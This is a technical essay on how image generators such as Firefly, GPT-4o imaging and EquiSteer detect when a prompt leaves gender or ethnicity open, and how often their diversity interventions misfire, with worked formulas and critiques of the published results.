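In the Adobe support forum thread *generating incorrect nationalities* (2024), an Adobe employee explained in October 2023 that Firefly uses the location in a customer's profile, and that naming an ethnicity in the prompt "will override the region default". By August 2025 the source of the location had apparently changed. In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen* ("All photos with people mostly contain people of colour"), a customer posting as itsf999 (2025) complained that Firefly filled group pictures with people who looked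 nothing like the customer's European clients. An Adobe employee replied that Firefly uses geolocation, and that for anyone on a VPN it uses the VPN's location.

A regional target makes gate errors harder to detect. If the gate wrongly treats ethnicity as open for "a Viking", a user in Norway will probably still get mostly plausible Vikings, because the local distribution resembles the correct one, but a user in India will get Indian Vikings from the same prompt. A test from a single location therefore can't measure how often Firefly's gate is wrong.

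In March 2024, the journalist Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, tried prompts like those that had embarrassed Google. Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black men and women at the US constitutional convention of 1787, and Black Vikings. The prompts only implied ethnicity, so an override triggered only by a named ethnicity wouldn't have prevented these failures.

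His fourth test is worse for Adobe because the prompt specified both ethnicity and gender. He asked for a comic book character who was an old white man. One of the four pictures showed such a man, and the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. The pictures covered every combination of the two races and two genders, as one would expect if the gate had treated both attributes as open. Four pictures are too few to estimate a rate, but they contradict the employee's assurance that a stated ethnicity overrides the default.

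The word "white" may be part of the explanation. Volunteers on the forum advise customers to write "Caucasian" because Firefly often applies "white" to the clothes, which would leave the race open even though the user had stated it. But this can't explain the two women, since "man" isn't ambiguous in that way.

Forum users report getting people of ethnicities they had not asked for, and not getting those they had. One got a single northern European among four Vikings, and adding "northern European" to the prompt barely changed the pictures. Another asked for Black people in several ways and got none. A third, in Canada, asked for a group of humanoid AIs and got Indian and African American women with some technology attached. These reports are weak evidence of how often such errors occur, since people mostly post when something has gone wrong. One volunteer, also in Europe, replied to the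 user itsf999 that the mix of skin colours there looked different.

Adobe told Albergotti that Firefly isn't meant for photorealistic pictures of historical events, that the images were "inadvertently off base", and that it could fix such problems by retraining or adjusting filters. The first point doesn't apply to a comic book character. Adobe publishes no error rate for its diversity rule, although it has assessed more than 25,000 prompts and 50,000 images and could probably calculate one. Adobe's German fact sheet on Firefly's ethics describes committees, impact assessments and feedback buttons, but not when the diversity rule applies. In at least one independent measurement, Friedrich and colleagues tested Firefly on DivBench.

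### OpenAI's two tests of 4o image generation

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) is the closest any of these companies has come to publishing an error rate. It covers 4o image generation, which is part of the language model GPT-4o and has no separate diffusion model. OpenAI describes no added rewriting step for diversity. It wants the model itself to fill in missing details to suit the context, and plans to improve this by using more diverse examples in the later stages of training.

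OpenAI ran one test on open prompts, such as "a doctor", and another on prompts whose attributes it considered settled, such as "The founding fathers". The open prompts included requests for individuals and for groups. OpenAI generated 20 sets of results per prompt and counted how many prompts ever produced more than one gender or race. It also calculated the Shannon entropy of the results, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

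$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories and $p_i$ is the share of images in category $i$. A prompt that always gives the same gender scores 0, and an even split scores 1. For prompts about individuals, the results were as follows, with the test on settled prompts in the last row:

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 86% | 79% |
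| Prompts that produced both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Share of white people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Images that matched the expected attributes of settled prompts | 92% | 97% |

The newer system, 4o, is better on every row, but its results for gender are still poor. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 images showed the same gender. If each image were equally likely to show a man or a woman, this would happen for about one prompt in 500,000. If each image had only a 10% chance of showing a woman, it would still happen for just 12% of prompts. So for many prompts, 4o almost always shows the same gender.

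Images of groups were much more balanced, with 56% men and 44% women, and both genders appeared for every prompt. A model that varies the people within a group can still draw the same kind of person in every picture of one person. This matters because a user who asks for "a doctor" usually wants one doctor.

The 86% figure for DALL-E 3 also appears to conflict with OpenAI's 2023 finding that the people in the model's images were mostly female. The difference probably comes from the prompts. OpenAI's finding came from trial users' own requests, while the later figure comes from a prepared set of prompts that included occupations. OpenAI had also changed ChatGPT's instructions between the two measurements. Whether a system defaults to men or women depends partly on who is using it and what they request.

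OpenAI tested prompts for groups it considers demographically uniform and counted how often the people in the images had the expected attributes, which roughly measures over-diversification. Mismatches fell from 8% with DALL-E 3 to 3% with 4o. 4o also produced more variety on prompts that left demographics open, and a change in the default alone would be unlikely to cause both improvements. A low mismatch rate by itself is weak evidence that a generator applies diversity only when it should, because one that drew white men for every prompt would always depict the Founding Fathers correctly.

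Even so, the 3% figure comes from finished images, so it can include mistakes by the image model or by whatever labelled the faces, as well as any made by a gate. OpenAI lists only two of the prompts and doesn't publish how many there are. The set contains only uniform groups, so it leaves out cases like the Roman legionary, where several ethnicities are plausible but not all. OpenAI also considers the test saturated, meaning that the system already scores too high for the test to show much further progress.

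OpenAI says it expects the system to follow stated attributes such as gender or ethnicity even if the picture then contradicts history, so a request for a female pope should produce one. Its test mostly doesn't measure this, because prompts that specify demographics are supposed to be excluded. However, one of the two published examples, "A stereotypical Indian person", names a demographic group. There is no figure for how often 4o draws a woman when asked for "a male nurse".

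OpenAI says its long-term goal is to produce results that fit each user's location, which Adobe already tries to do. Reaching that goal would create the same difficulty for outside testers.

### Model documents since late 2025

OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) includes no version of either test, so it gives no results for open prompts and no update of the 97% figure. It reports how well OpenAI's filters caught forbidden content in 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, how the company handles biological risks and how it marks images as AI-generated. The new system's thinking mode can search the web before drawing, which might help with implied attributes, but OpenAI reports no test of that. The only recent figures for OpenAI's defaults come from outsiders. Balestri's audit *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, for example, found that GPT Image 1.5, the previous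 version, drew mostly men for prompts like "a person".

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) also do not explain whether the system still varies the people it depicts when a prompt leaves their attributes open. Both list "historically accurate scenes" among the things the models can produce. Their evidence consists mainly of ratings from people who compared pictures side by side, for skills such as rendering text, editing photos and drawing infographics.

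Balestri's results suggest that an earlier model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, varied gender and ethnicity very little. It drew mostly white women for the open prompts, far from the range of people Raghavan described in 2024. Google may have weakened the intervention after the suspension, dropped it, or kept it behind a gate that rarely activates it. All of these would produce similar pictures, so outside auditors can't tell which happened. On its product page for Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google DeepMind says it runs evaluations on "representation", but neither model's card includes the results or an error rate for a gate.

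## Detecting open attributes from the prompt's words and text embedding

Researchers have published their methods in more detail than companies have, so it is easier to see how their gates work and where those gates fail. The gates that need the least compute use only the prompt and run before the image model starts generating. They either check for particular words or compare the prompt's text embedding with those of other prompts.

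### Lists of demographic words

The simplest gate is a list of words for each attribute. The list for gender might contain "man", "woman", "male" and "female", and the list for ethnicity "Black", "white" and "Asian". If the prompt contains a word from the gender list, the gate blocks the intervention for gender. If it contains none, the gate treats gender as open. These invented prompts show what such a gate would do:

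| Prompt | Listed words | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a male nurse" | "male" | Block gender, vary ethnicity | Correct |
| "a pope" | None | Vary gender | Over-diversification |
| "a doctor in a white coat" | "white" | Block ethnicity | Under-diversification |
| "a male doctor talking to a nurse" | "male" | Block gender for both people | Under-diversification for the nurse |
| "a nurse, male or female" | "male", "female" | Block gender | Under-diversification, though the user asked for either |
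| "una doctora" (Spanish for a female doctor) | None | Vary gender | Over-diversification |

A developer can fix some word-list errors by adding words such as "pope", "king" and "actress", along with their translations, to the gender list. This works when a single word determines the attribute, but not for "a US president in the 1890s", where neither "president" nor the date is enough alone.

The "white coat" error needs a different fix, such as counting "white" only when the next word refers to a person. That rule handles "a white doctor" and "a white coat" correctly, but it fails on "a cook in a white chef's hat". Avoiding that error would require identifying which noun each adjective describes, which a word list cannot do.

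Still, a word list takes almost no compute, handles each attribute separately, and produces decisions that anyone can trace. It is fairly reliable when the prompt states an attribute plainly. Its main weakness is implied attributes, the same kind that embarrassed Google.

### How Fair Mapping balances an embedding

A text embedding might help detect open attributes because it places prompts with similar meanings close together, even if they share few words. *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses embeddings both to reduce demographic skew and to decide when to intervene.

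The method adds a small linear network, $M$, between the text encoder and the image model, and leaves the weights of both unchanged. For each keyword, such as "doctor", the training data contain a neutral prompt ("an image of a doctor") and one prompt per attribute value ("an image of a male doctor", "an image of a female doctor"). The neutral prompt's embedding is $f_0$ and the others are $f_1$ to $f_n$, where $n$ is the number of attribute values (two for gender). The network maps each $f_j$ to $v_j = M(f_j)$.

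Training minimizes two losses. The consistency loss is the average squared distance by which the network moves the embeddings, so it discourages changes of meaning:

$$L_{text} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{j=0}^{n}\|v_j-f_j\|^2$$

The fairness loss measures how unequal the distances are between the neutral prompt and its gendered or racial versions:

$$L_{fair} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(d_j-\bar{d})^2}$$

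Here, $d_j$ is the straight-line distance between $v_0$ and $v_j$, and $\bar{d}$ is the average of these distances. The loss is zero when the neutral prompt is equally far from every version. The total loss is $L = L_{text} + \lambda L_{fair}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$ in the experiments.

Suppose, to simplify, that the three doctor prompts lie on a line, with the male version at 0, the neutral one at 0.4 and the female one at 1. The neutral prompt is 0.4 from the male version and 0.6 from the female one, so $L_{fair}$ is 0.1 and the total loss is 0.01. If the network moves only the neutral prompt, to 0.5, the distances become equal and $L_{fair}$ drops to zero, but $L_{text}$ rises by $0.1^2/3$, or about 0.0033. The total loss is still lower than before, so training favours the move.

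The result depends on scale, because the first loss squares the distances and the second doesn't. If the positions were 0, 4 and 10, making the distances equal would raise the total from 0.1 to 0.33, and training would move the neutral prompt only a small part of the way.

Equal embedding distances also don't guarantee equal numbers of men and women in the pictures. *LightFair*, a 2025 method that balances these distances by fine-tuning the text encoder, is based on the finding that the image model's noise prediction network amplifies the imbalance it receives. Li and colleagues found a few occupations whose embeddings leaned female but whose pictures showed mostly men.

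### Fair Mapping's detector

Li and colleagues recognized that the network could mishandle a prompt like "an image of a male doctor", so they put a gate in front of it, which they call a detector. The main text of their first version describes a check for keywords such as occupations and emotions. The appendix describes something more elaborate:

1. A pre-trained text encoder measures the distance between the user's prompt and every training prompt, both neutral and with attributes.
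2. The detector finds the nearest training prompt. If even that one is farther away than a set threshold, the user's prompt skips the mapping.
3. If the nearest training prompt is close enough, the detector checks it for attribute words. If it contains one, the user's prompt skips the mapping.
4. If it contains none, the detector replaces the user's prompt with the training prompt and sends that through the mapping.

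For example, "a portrait of a doctor" should have an embedding nearest to "an image of a doctor" and get debiased, while "a gentleman doctor" should be nearest to "an image of a male doctor" and skip debiasing. A word list would miss the second prompt unless it included "gentleman".

Algorithm 1, the pseudocode in the appendix, swaps the last two branches. A developer who copied it would build a gate that lets neutral prompts bypass the network and replaces prompts that state an attribute. The explanation beside it gives the order described above, which is the only one that makes sense.

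Replacing the prompt has a serious drawback even when the gate is right about gender. If "a doctor cycling through Lisbon" is close enough to "an image of a doctor" to be replaced by it, the user loses the bicycle and the city. A stricter threshold would protect such details but leave the skewed default in place for more prompts with unusual wording. Li and colleagues give no value for the threshold.

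The replacement can also remove a stated attribute. Li and colleagues train separate mappings for gender and race, and the training prompts for race don't mention gender, so the race mapping may place "a male nurse" nearest to "an image of a nurse". The detector would correctly treat race as open, but the replacement would drop "male" from the prompt.

The 150 occupations include "waitress" and "hostess", which refer to women. The neutral training prompt "an image of a waitress" contains no separate word for gender, so the detector treats gender as open, and the mapping is meant to balance it. Doing so improves the fairness score, because the target is equal shares of men and women for every keyword.

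Li and colleagues report no accuracy for the detector. Their fairness tests use the same fixed wording as the training prompts, so every test prompt has an exact match in the training set, which makes the detector's task trivial. The tests don't include paraphrases, prompts that state an attribute, such as "a male doctor", or prompts about historical figures.

### What the Fair Mapping experiments found

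Li and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the 150 occupations and 20 words for emotion or character, such as "confident". They measured bias as the root-mean-square difference between each group's share and an equal share, averaged over the keywords. With two genders, this measure equals the parity gap.

| Prompts | Attribute | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With Fair Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
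| Occupations | Gender | 0.447 | 0.363 |
| Emotions | Gender | 0.465 | 0.211 |
| Occupations | Race | 0.260 | 0.223 |
| Emotions | Race | 0.189 | 0.118 |

Fair Mapping reduced the gender gap for occupations modestly, from 0.447 (a split of about 95/5) to 0.363 (about 86/14). The split for emotion prompts improved much more, from about 97/3 to about 71/29. Unified Concept Editing, an earlier method that edits the cross-attention layers, reached a gender gap of 0.380 for occupations, only slightly worse than Fair Mapping.

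These labels come from the preprint. The version that Li and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 adds age, but its table gives a race score of 0.465 for occupations. That is impossible, because with four racial groups the measure can't exceed 0.433, the score when every picture shows the same race. The percentage improvements in that version's text also match the preprint's labels, so its table is almost certainly mislabelled.

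It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from making the distances equal. When Li and colleagues trained the network with only the consistency loss, the gender gap for occupations still fell to 0.403, which accounts for about half of the total improvement. That loss shouldn't reduce bias, because it is lowest when the network leaves the embeddings unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the network reproduces the embeddings imperfectly and loses some of their gender associations, and it may lose other details too.

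The quality results fit that explanation. For occupations, the gender mapping lowered CLIP-Score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, from 0.232 to 0.202. Li and colleagues prefer a variant that gives any picture without a person a score of zero, and Fair Mapping raised that score from 0.134 to 0.149. But it also raised the share of pictures with a person from 59% to 92%. If these figures come from the same pictures, dividing the score by the share shows that the average among pictures with a person fell from about 0.23 to 0.16. Fair Mapping apparently produced many more pictures of people, but those pictures matched their prompts less well.

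More than 200 participants rated pictures from 1 to 5. For occupations, they found the gender-balanced pictures more realistic than the originals (3.01 against 2.76) but a worse match for the description (3.08 against 3.68). Li and colleagues had removed low-scoring samples first, so the ratings are probably too high for all the methods.

The strongest result is the method's speed. Training on 150 occupations took 50 minutes, and generating 100 images took 434 seconds, compared with 424 without the method. Fair Diffusion, which steers during generation, took 1,463 seconds.

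### A weak push instead of a gate

In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) try to make the intervention weak enough to be safe on any prompt, so that it corrects bias in images for "a photo of a CEO" without harming those for "a photo of a car".

Kim and colleagues first tested whether adjusting the random starting noise could produce less common results. They generated pictures of female CEOs, added noise to them, and then removed it using the neutral prompt "a photo of a CEO". Women appeared more often than when generation started from fresh noise. The less common gender also appeared more often for doctors, nurses and teachers, with 1,000 images for each profession. They conclude that the noise patterns leading to these pictures lie close together in what they call minority regions, so a small change to the noise might be enough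 to reach one.

Weakening the prompt's influence made the majority gender less common, whether by lowering the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, or by adding random noise to the text embedding. But both methods also made the pictures match their prompts less well, so Kim and colleagues looked for a way to change only the attribute.

Their method subtracts the embedding of an empty prompt from the embedding of a word like "female" to get a direction for that attribute:

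$$a_k = \phi(k) - \phi(\text{empty prompt})$$

Here $\phi$ is the text encoder and $k$ is the attribute word. For each image, the program chooses $k$ at random and adds part of this direction to the prompt's embedding, but only from the end-of-text marker onwards. This leaves the vectors for the user's words unchanged. The positions after the marker contain filler, because the encoder pads every prompt to a fixed length.

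This suggests why a stated attribute might survive. In "a male doctor", the vector for "male" still affects the image through cross-attention and counteracts the weak push towards "female". The push has less to overcome in "a doctor", since no word states a gender. However, the design doesn't check whether the prompt states an attribute. It tends to preserve stated attributes because they are usually stronger than the push, so whether they survive depends on how strong the push is.

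That makes the strength of the push hard to set, because it has to overcome the default for "a CEO" but not the word "male" in "a male CEO". It also has to leave "a pope" unchanged, although that prompt has no gender word to counteract it. A fixed strength might work for all three prompts on one model and fail on another with different defaults. Kim and colleagues mention that Stable Diffusion 3 generates almost only women for "CEO", the opposite of version 1.5.

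*LightFair* also limits its intervention. It samples in two stages and restricts when the debiased text encoder takes part in generation, which is meant to protect image quality. It does not classify prompts to select which ones to debias.

### FairImagen's popes

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, also have no gate, although they did test prompts that imply a gender. Their method removes demographic information from the embedding. It starts from training prompts with known attributes, such as "a lady playing computer", and looks for a set of directions, $P$, that preserves as much of the embeddings as possible while leaving out the differences between groups:

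$$\min_{P^\top P = I} \; -\mathrm{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma_X P) + \lambda\|BP\|_F^2$$

The first term rewards directions in which the training embeddings vary a lot, as measured by their covariance $\Sigma_X$. The second penalizes directions that carry information about the groups, which $B$ summarizes with one row per group. The program projects every new prompt onto the directions that remain. It then adds back a random amount of a group direction, because faces otherwise tend to look neutral. Firefighters, for example, appear without beards.

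Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 occupations and 12 images per prompt. Their fairness score is 1 when groups appear in equal shares and 0 when only one group appears. FairImagen raised the gender score from 0.167 to 0.560, which corresponds to a change in the average split from about 92/8 to about 72/28. Writing a gender into the prompt for each image scored higher, at 0.732. FairImagen slightly lowered the scores for image quality and prompt matching.

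Fu and colleagues then tried the prompts "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". Writing genders into the prompts produced some images of women, whereas FairImagen's images remained mostly male. They take this as evidence that FairImagen "adapts to prompt intent".

That conclusion seems too strong. FairImagen applies the same projection to "the Pope" and "a firefighter", and nothing in it represents the rules of the Catholic Church. The popes probably stay male because the word's association with men is too strong, or too entangled with the rest of its meaning, for the projection to remove. Fu and colleagues list entangled bias as a limitation and warn that the method may work less well on prompts tied to a historical or cultural context. Incomplete removal could also explain why ordinary occupations were still at 72 to 28. Three prompts are too few to tell whether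 FairImagen leaves popes unchanged more reliably than occupations.

Prompts that state an attribute are probably most at risk from FairImagen's projection. FairImagen uses phrases like "a lady" and "an Asian man" to learn what to remove, so the projection should weaken the words a user would write to specify a person. Fu and colleagues report no test of prompts like "a male nurse".

### When a stereotype looks like a specification

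All these methods depend on embeddings that reflect how people use words. "Nurse" is close to words for women because most nurses in the training text and pictures are women, while "actress" is close to them because it means a woman. An embedding distance can show that both prompts lean female, but not whether the word means a woman or is only associated with women.

A stereotype can skew images more than a stated gender does. In the EquiSteer experiments described earlier, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men for 99.3% of the technicians whose gender was open, but for only 96% of those prompted as "a male teacher". No cutoff would classify both prompts correctly. A gate that treated any skew above 95% as a specified gender would leave both alone, and one that required 98% would leave the technicians alone and intervene on the male teachers. These figures come from finished images, but a cutoff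 on embedding distances would have the same problem whenever a stereotype skews the embedding as much as a word that specifies gender.

Fair Mapping's detector avoids part of this problem by comparing each prompt with neutral and gendered versions of the same occupation. "A nurse" is nearest to "an image of a nurse", however strongly the word is associated with women. But this works only for occupations in the training set. "Midwife" isn't in it, so the nearest prompt could be "an image of a female nurse". The detector would then classify the prompt as specifying a woman, and the skewed default would remain. The same kind of association could also produce a correct decision. "A pope" could be nearest to "an image of a male clergy", since "clergy" is one of the keywords, and the detector would correctly leave the prompt unchanged.

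A developer could use a word list for stated attributes and an embedding to catch paraphrases such as "a gentleman doctor". This combination would probably fix many of the errors in the table at the start of this section. It would not make "a person in Kyoto in 1750" any easier to classify, because an embedding captures who lived there only as far as captions reflected it.

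## Detecting stated attributes inside the image model

A gate can also detect stated attributes inside the image model, once the prompt has begun to influence the picture. The fullest published example is EquiSteer, a steering method that Gaintseva and colleagues released in July 2026. Its gate runs once per image, at the first denoising step, when the picture is still noise.

Even before a face forms, the cross-attention layers carry information about the prompt. The noise affects how they weight the tokens, but the tokens' values come from the prompt alone, so a word like "male" should have a detectable effect on the layers' output.

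### Computing a steering vector

To find that trace, EquiSteer needs a steering vector for each attribute value. The recipe comes from a method for removing unwanted concepts from pictures, which Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) presented in *CASteer*:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach".
2. Generate an image from each prompt and save the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.
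3. Average each output over all regions of the image, then over all prompts of the same kind.
4. Subtract one average from the other and scale the difference to length 1.

For attribute value $a$, layer $l$ and step $t$, this gives

$$s^a_{lt} = \frac{\bar{c}^{\,+}_{lt} - \bar{c}^{\,-}_{lt}}{\|\bar{c}^{\,+}_{lt} - \bar{c}^{\,-}_{lt}\|}$$

where $\bar{c}^{\,+}$ is the average output for prompts with the attribute and $\bar{c}^{\,-}$ the average for the others. (The CASteer paper prints the squared length in the denominator, but only the plain length gives a vector of length 1.)

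For gender, EquiSteer combines nine pairs of subjects with 14 contexts, such as "playing guitar" and "in a futuristic spaceship", to make 126 prompt pairs. The variety helps average out everything except gender. For each race, it uses 210 pairs, each comparing a prompt that names the race with the same prompt without it.

The gender vectors therefore contrast men with women, not prompts that state a gender with prompts that don't. They measure how male or female the layer's output is, regardless of the cause. This is a problem when a job is strongly associated with one gender.

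### The gate's decision

At one chosen layer and the first step, the gate calculates the dot product of the steering vector with the output at each region $k$, and keeps the largest:

$$d^a = \max_k \langle c_k, s^a \rangle$$

The dot product measures how far the output points in the vector's direction. Gaintseva and colleagues use the maximum because the evidence may sit in a small part of the picture. They then set a threshold for each attribute value, midway between two averages:

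$$\text{thr}^a = \frac{\bar{d}^a_{\text{specific}} + \bar{d}^a_{\text{neutral}}}{2}$$

The first average comes from prompts that state the attribute and the second from prompts that leave it open. For gender, the open prompts are "A photo of a cleaner" and "A photo of a counselor", and the prompts that state gender add "male" or "female" to these. If $d^a$ exceeds its threshold for any value of the attribute, the gate blocks the intervention and the model generates the image as usual.

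Suppose, using invented numbers, that each output contains only two numbers, the picture has three regions, and the male vector is (0.6, 0.8). The female vector is then (−0.6, −0.8), because EquiSteer computes both from the same pairs and only swaps the order of subtraction. Suppose also that the male signal averages 2 for open prompts and 6 for "male" prompts, so its threshold is 4. The female signal averages −1 for open prompts and 3 for "female" prompts, so its threshold is 1.

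| Prompt | Outputs at the three regions | Male signal | Female signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | (1, 1), (3, 1), (0, 1) | 2.6 | −0.8 | Intervene |
| "a male doctor" | (1, 2), (5, 4), (0, 1) | 6.2 | −0.8 | Leave alone |
| "a technician" | (1, 2), (3, 3), (0, 1) | 4.2 | −0.8 | Leave alone (wrong) |

For "a male doctor", the second region gives the largest value, 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2. The gate could fail in the technician row, where the prompt states no gender. If the model associates technicians strongly enough with men, the signal passes the threshold and the skewed default remains.

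### Steering an open prompt

When the gate allows the intervention, EquiSteer picks an attribute value at random with equal odds. At every cross-attention layer and every step, it first removes whatever signal is already there for that concept, then adds the chosen one:

$$c' = (I - UU^\top)\,c, \qquad c'' = c' + \alpha\, s^a$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's steering vectors, so $c'$ has no component along any of them. The strength $\alpha$ is the average signal at that layer and step from prompts that state the attribute. Finally, the program rescales the result to its original length.

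In the invented example, suppose the draw gives "female" for the doctor's second region, (3, 1). Its male signal is 2.6, so the program subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (1.44, −1.08), which has no signal for either gender. With $\alpha = 3$, adding the female vector gives (−0.36, −3.48), and rescaling gives about (−0.33, −3.15). Without the removal step, the existing male signal would have counteracted the push towards "female", which can produce faces of ambiguous gender.

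### One gate per concept

Gender, race and age each have their own vectors, thresholds and random draw. For "a female doctor", the female signal should exceed its threshold, so the gender gate blocks the gender intervention. The signals for all five races should stay below their thresholds, so the race gate allows the race intervention and the pictures show women of different races.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested several concepts at once, but only on prompts that left all of them open. Varying gender, race, age and body type together on SDXL reduced the gender gap from 0.381 to 0.012, the race gap from 0.192 to 0.047 and the age gap from 0.276 to 0.158. The interventions can therefore run together. The design also predicts that "a female doctor" will keep her gender while her race varies, but these results don't test that. Oddly, the gender gap was larger, at 0.075, when gender was varied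 alone, although the gender intervention works the same way in both cases.

### What the gate adds

The comparison of EquiSteer's three versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, described earlier, also included prompts for women:

| Version | Gap on open prompts (best: 0) | "Female" prompts (best: 0.5) | "Male" prompts (best: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | 0.165 | 0.481 | 0.379 |
| Remove existing signal, then add | 0.095 | 0.394 | 0.230 |
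| Remove and add, with the gate | 0.051 | 0.492 | 0.495 |

All the numbers are distances from a 50% share, averaged over eight professions. The paper's text calls 0.230 a recall, which would mean only 23% of the pictures showed a man. A distance of 0.230 corresponds to 73% men, assuming most pictures matched the prompt for every profession.

The gate protects prompts that state a gender, and it also appears to have improved results on open prompts, from 0.095 to 0.051. The second effect is harder to explain, because on an open prompt a gate can only switch the intervention off, which normally brings back the skewed default. Some of the improvement may be noise, since the per-profession values for the first two versions are all round hundredths, which suggests that those runs used only about 100 images each.

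### How well the signal separates prompts

Gaintseva and colleagues also tested the gate's signal on its own, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the chance that a random image from a prompt that states an attribute scores higher than a random image from a prompt that leaves it open. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if three images from "male" prompts score 6, 5 and 3, and three from open prompts score 4, 2 and 1, eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89.

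The paper claims an AUROC of at least 0.988 for every combination of model and attribute with data. Its table contradicts this for gender on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where one direction scored 1.000 and the other 0.899, an average of 0.949. In the weaker direction, the default threshold misclassified 5% of open cases as stating a gender and missed 3% of stated ones. The other measured combinations meet the claim, and five of the eight in the table reached 1.000. The table has no value for race on SDXL.

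These scores come from very easy prompts. The test compares "A photo of a male cleaner" with "A photo of a cleaner", the same kind of prompts used to set the thresholds. The paper's automated procedure also uses these prompts to pick the layer with the highest AUROC. For race, the test used 20 images generated from prompts that stated the person's race, which is consistent with two prompts and ten random seeds each. Since the seed changes only the noise, those 20 images provide little evidence of how the gate handles other wordings.

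AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold. If a new set of open prompts scored between 5 and 6 and the matching "male" prompts scored between 7 and 8, the AUROC would be 1, but a gate with a threshold of 4 would still block the intervention for both sets.

The same limits apply to the tests on less visible attributes: being Muslim, Sikh or Christian, disability, heavy build, wealth and poverty. Gaintseva and colleagues tried two wordings of each, such as "a muslim man" and "a man wearing a hijab", and compared them with "a man". The AUROC was 1.000 in all 28 combinations of attribute, wording and model, with 20 images on each side. This suggests that SDXL and SANA represent these attributes distinctly enough for a gate to detect them. But every prompt that states an attribute adds words to "a man", and the tests included no control such as "a tall man" or "a man wearing a red hat". They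 therefore can't rule out that the "Muslim" signal also rises for unrelated descriptions. Gaintseva and colleagues note that they tested only detection for these concepts, not the full intervention.

### Moving the threshold

A more informative experiment multiplied all the thresholds by the same number. A multiplier of 0 makes the gate block every intervention, and a very high one removes the gate. The table gives the parity gap on open prompts and, in brackets, the share of "male" and "female" prompts that produced the requested gender.

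| Multiplier | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.430 (99%, 99%) | 0.375 (99%, 100%) | 0.463 (100%, 100%) |
| 1 (default) | 0.253 (99%, 99%) | 0.120 (99%, 100%) | 0.153 (100%, 100%) |
| 1.5 | 0.128 (99%, 93%) | 0.105 (99%, 100%) | 0.070 (100%, 90%) |
| 2 | 0.113 (96%, 88%) | 0.060 (98%, 100%) | 0.065 (56%, 59%) |

At its default threshold, EquiSteer preserved stated genders as well as the unmodified models did. Nearly all its errors were open prompts that it left unchanged. Doubling the threshold on SDXL halved the gap with almost no drawback, so many open prompts must have had signals between one and two times the default threshold. On SANA, the same change practically disabled the gate, and "male" and "female" prompts gave the right gender only slightly more than half the time. A developer would need to choose the threshold multiplier separately for each model.

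The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the gate blocked open prompts. If it blocked none of them at a multiplier of 2, and blocked images kept the model's usual skew, the default gaps imply that it blocked about 44% of the open-prompt images on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 19% on SDXL and 22% on SANA. If it still blocked some at a multiplier of 2, the true shares would be higher. Even the lowest estimate is well above the 5% from the calibration prompts.

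The default gaps in this experiment don't match the paper's main results, which are 0.051 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.075 for SDXL and 0.097 for SANA. The sweep used 100 images per profession instead of 1,000, but a sample that size would produce an average gap of only about 0.04 in a perfectly balanced generator, so it can't explain the default gap of 0.253. Another SDXL run in the supplement, used to check the image classifier, has a gap of 0.239. Some captions mention a second reproduction with a particular calibration, so the thresholds may have differed between runs. EquiSteer reduced the gap in all of these experiments, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

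Raising the threshold didn't help for race on SDXL. The gap stayed near 0.09, while the share of images showing the stated race fell from 86% at the default threshold to 62% at double that. The classifier makes these figures unreliable, though. When Gaintseva and colleagues compared CLIP with GPT-4o on SDXL images, CLIP gave the label "white" to only 26% of the people GPT-4o had labelled white. Two human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on race for 83% to 95% of the images, and with CLIP for only about half.

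By the annotators' count, EquiSteer reduced the share of white people in SDXL pictures from 68% to 16%, close to the 20% target. But by their gender labels, the share of women among 50 SANA pictures across the eight professions fell from 36% to 24% with EquiSteer. A share that low would be very unlikely if the steering had produced men and women equally often.

### Longer prompts and pairs of people

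Gaintseva and colleagues tried EquiSteer on 13 other templates without recalibrating it. The templates rephrased the standard prompt, added a setting and lighting, or described two people.

| Prompts | Gap on SDXL | Gap on SANA |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 0.376 → 0.100 | 0.457 → 0.100 |
| Long, with a setting | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.444 → 0.049 |
| Two people | 0.262 → 0.045 | 0.295 → 0.155 |

None of these templates states a gender, so although the experiment shows that steering still works on many open prompts, it does not show that the gate would preserve the stated gender in a prompt like "a male nurse working late at night".

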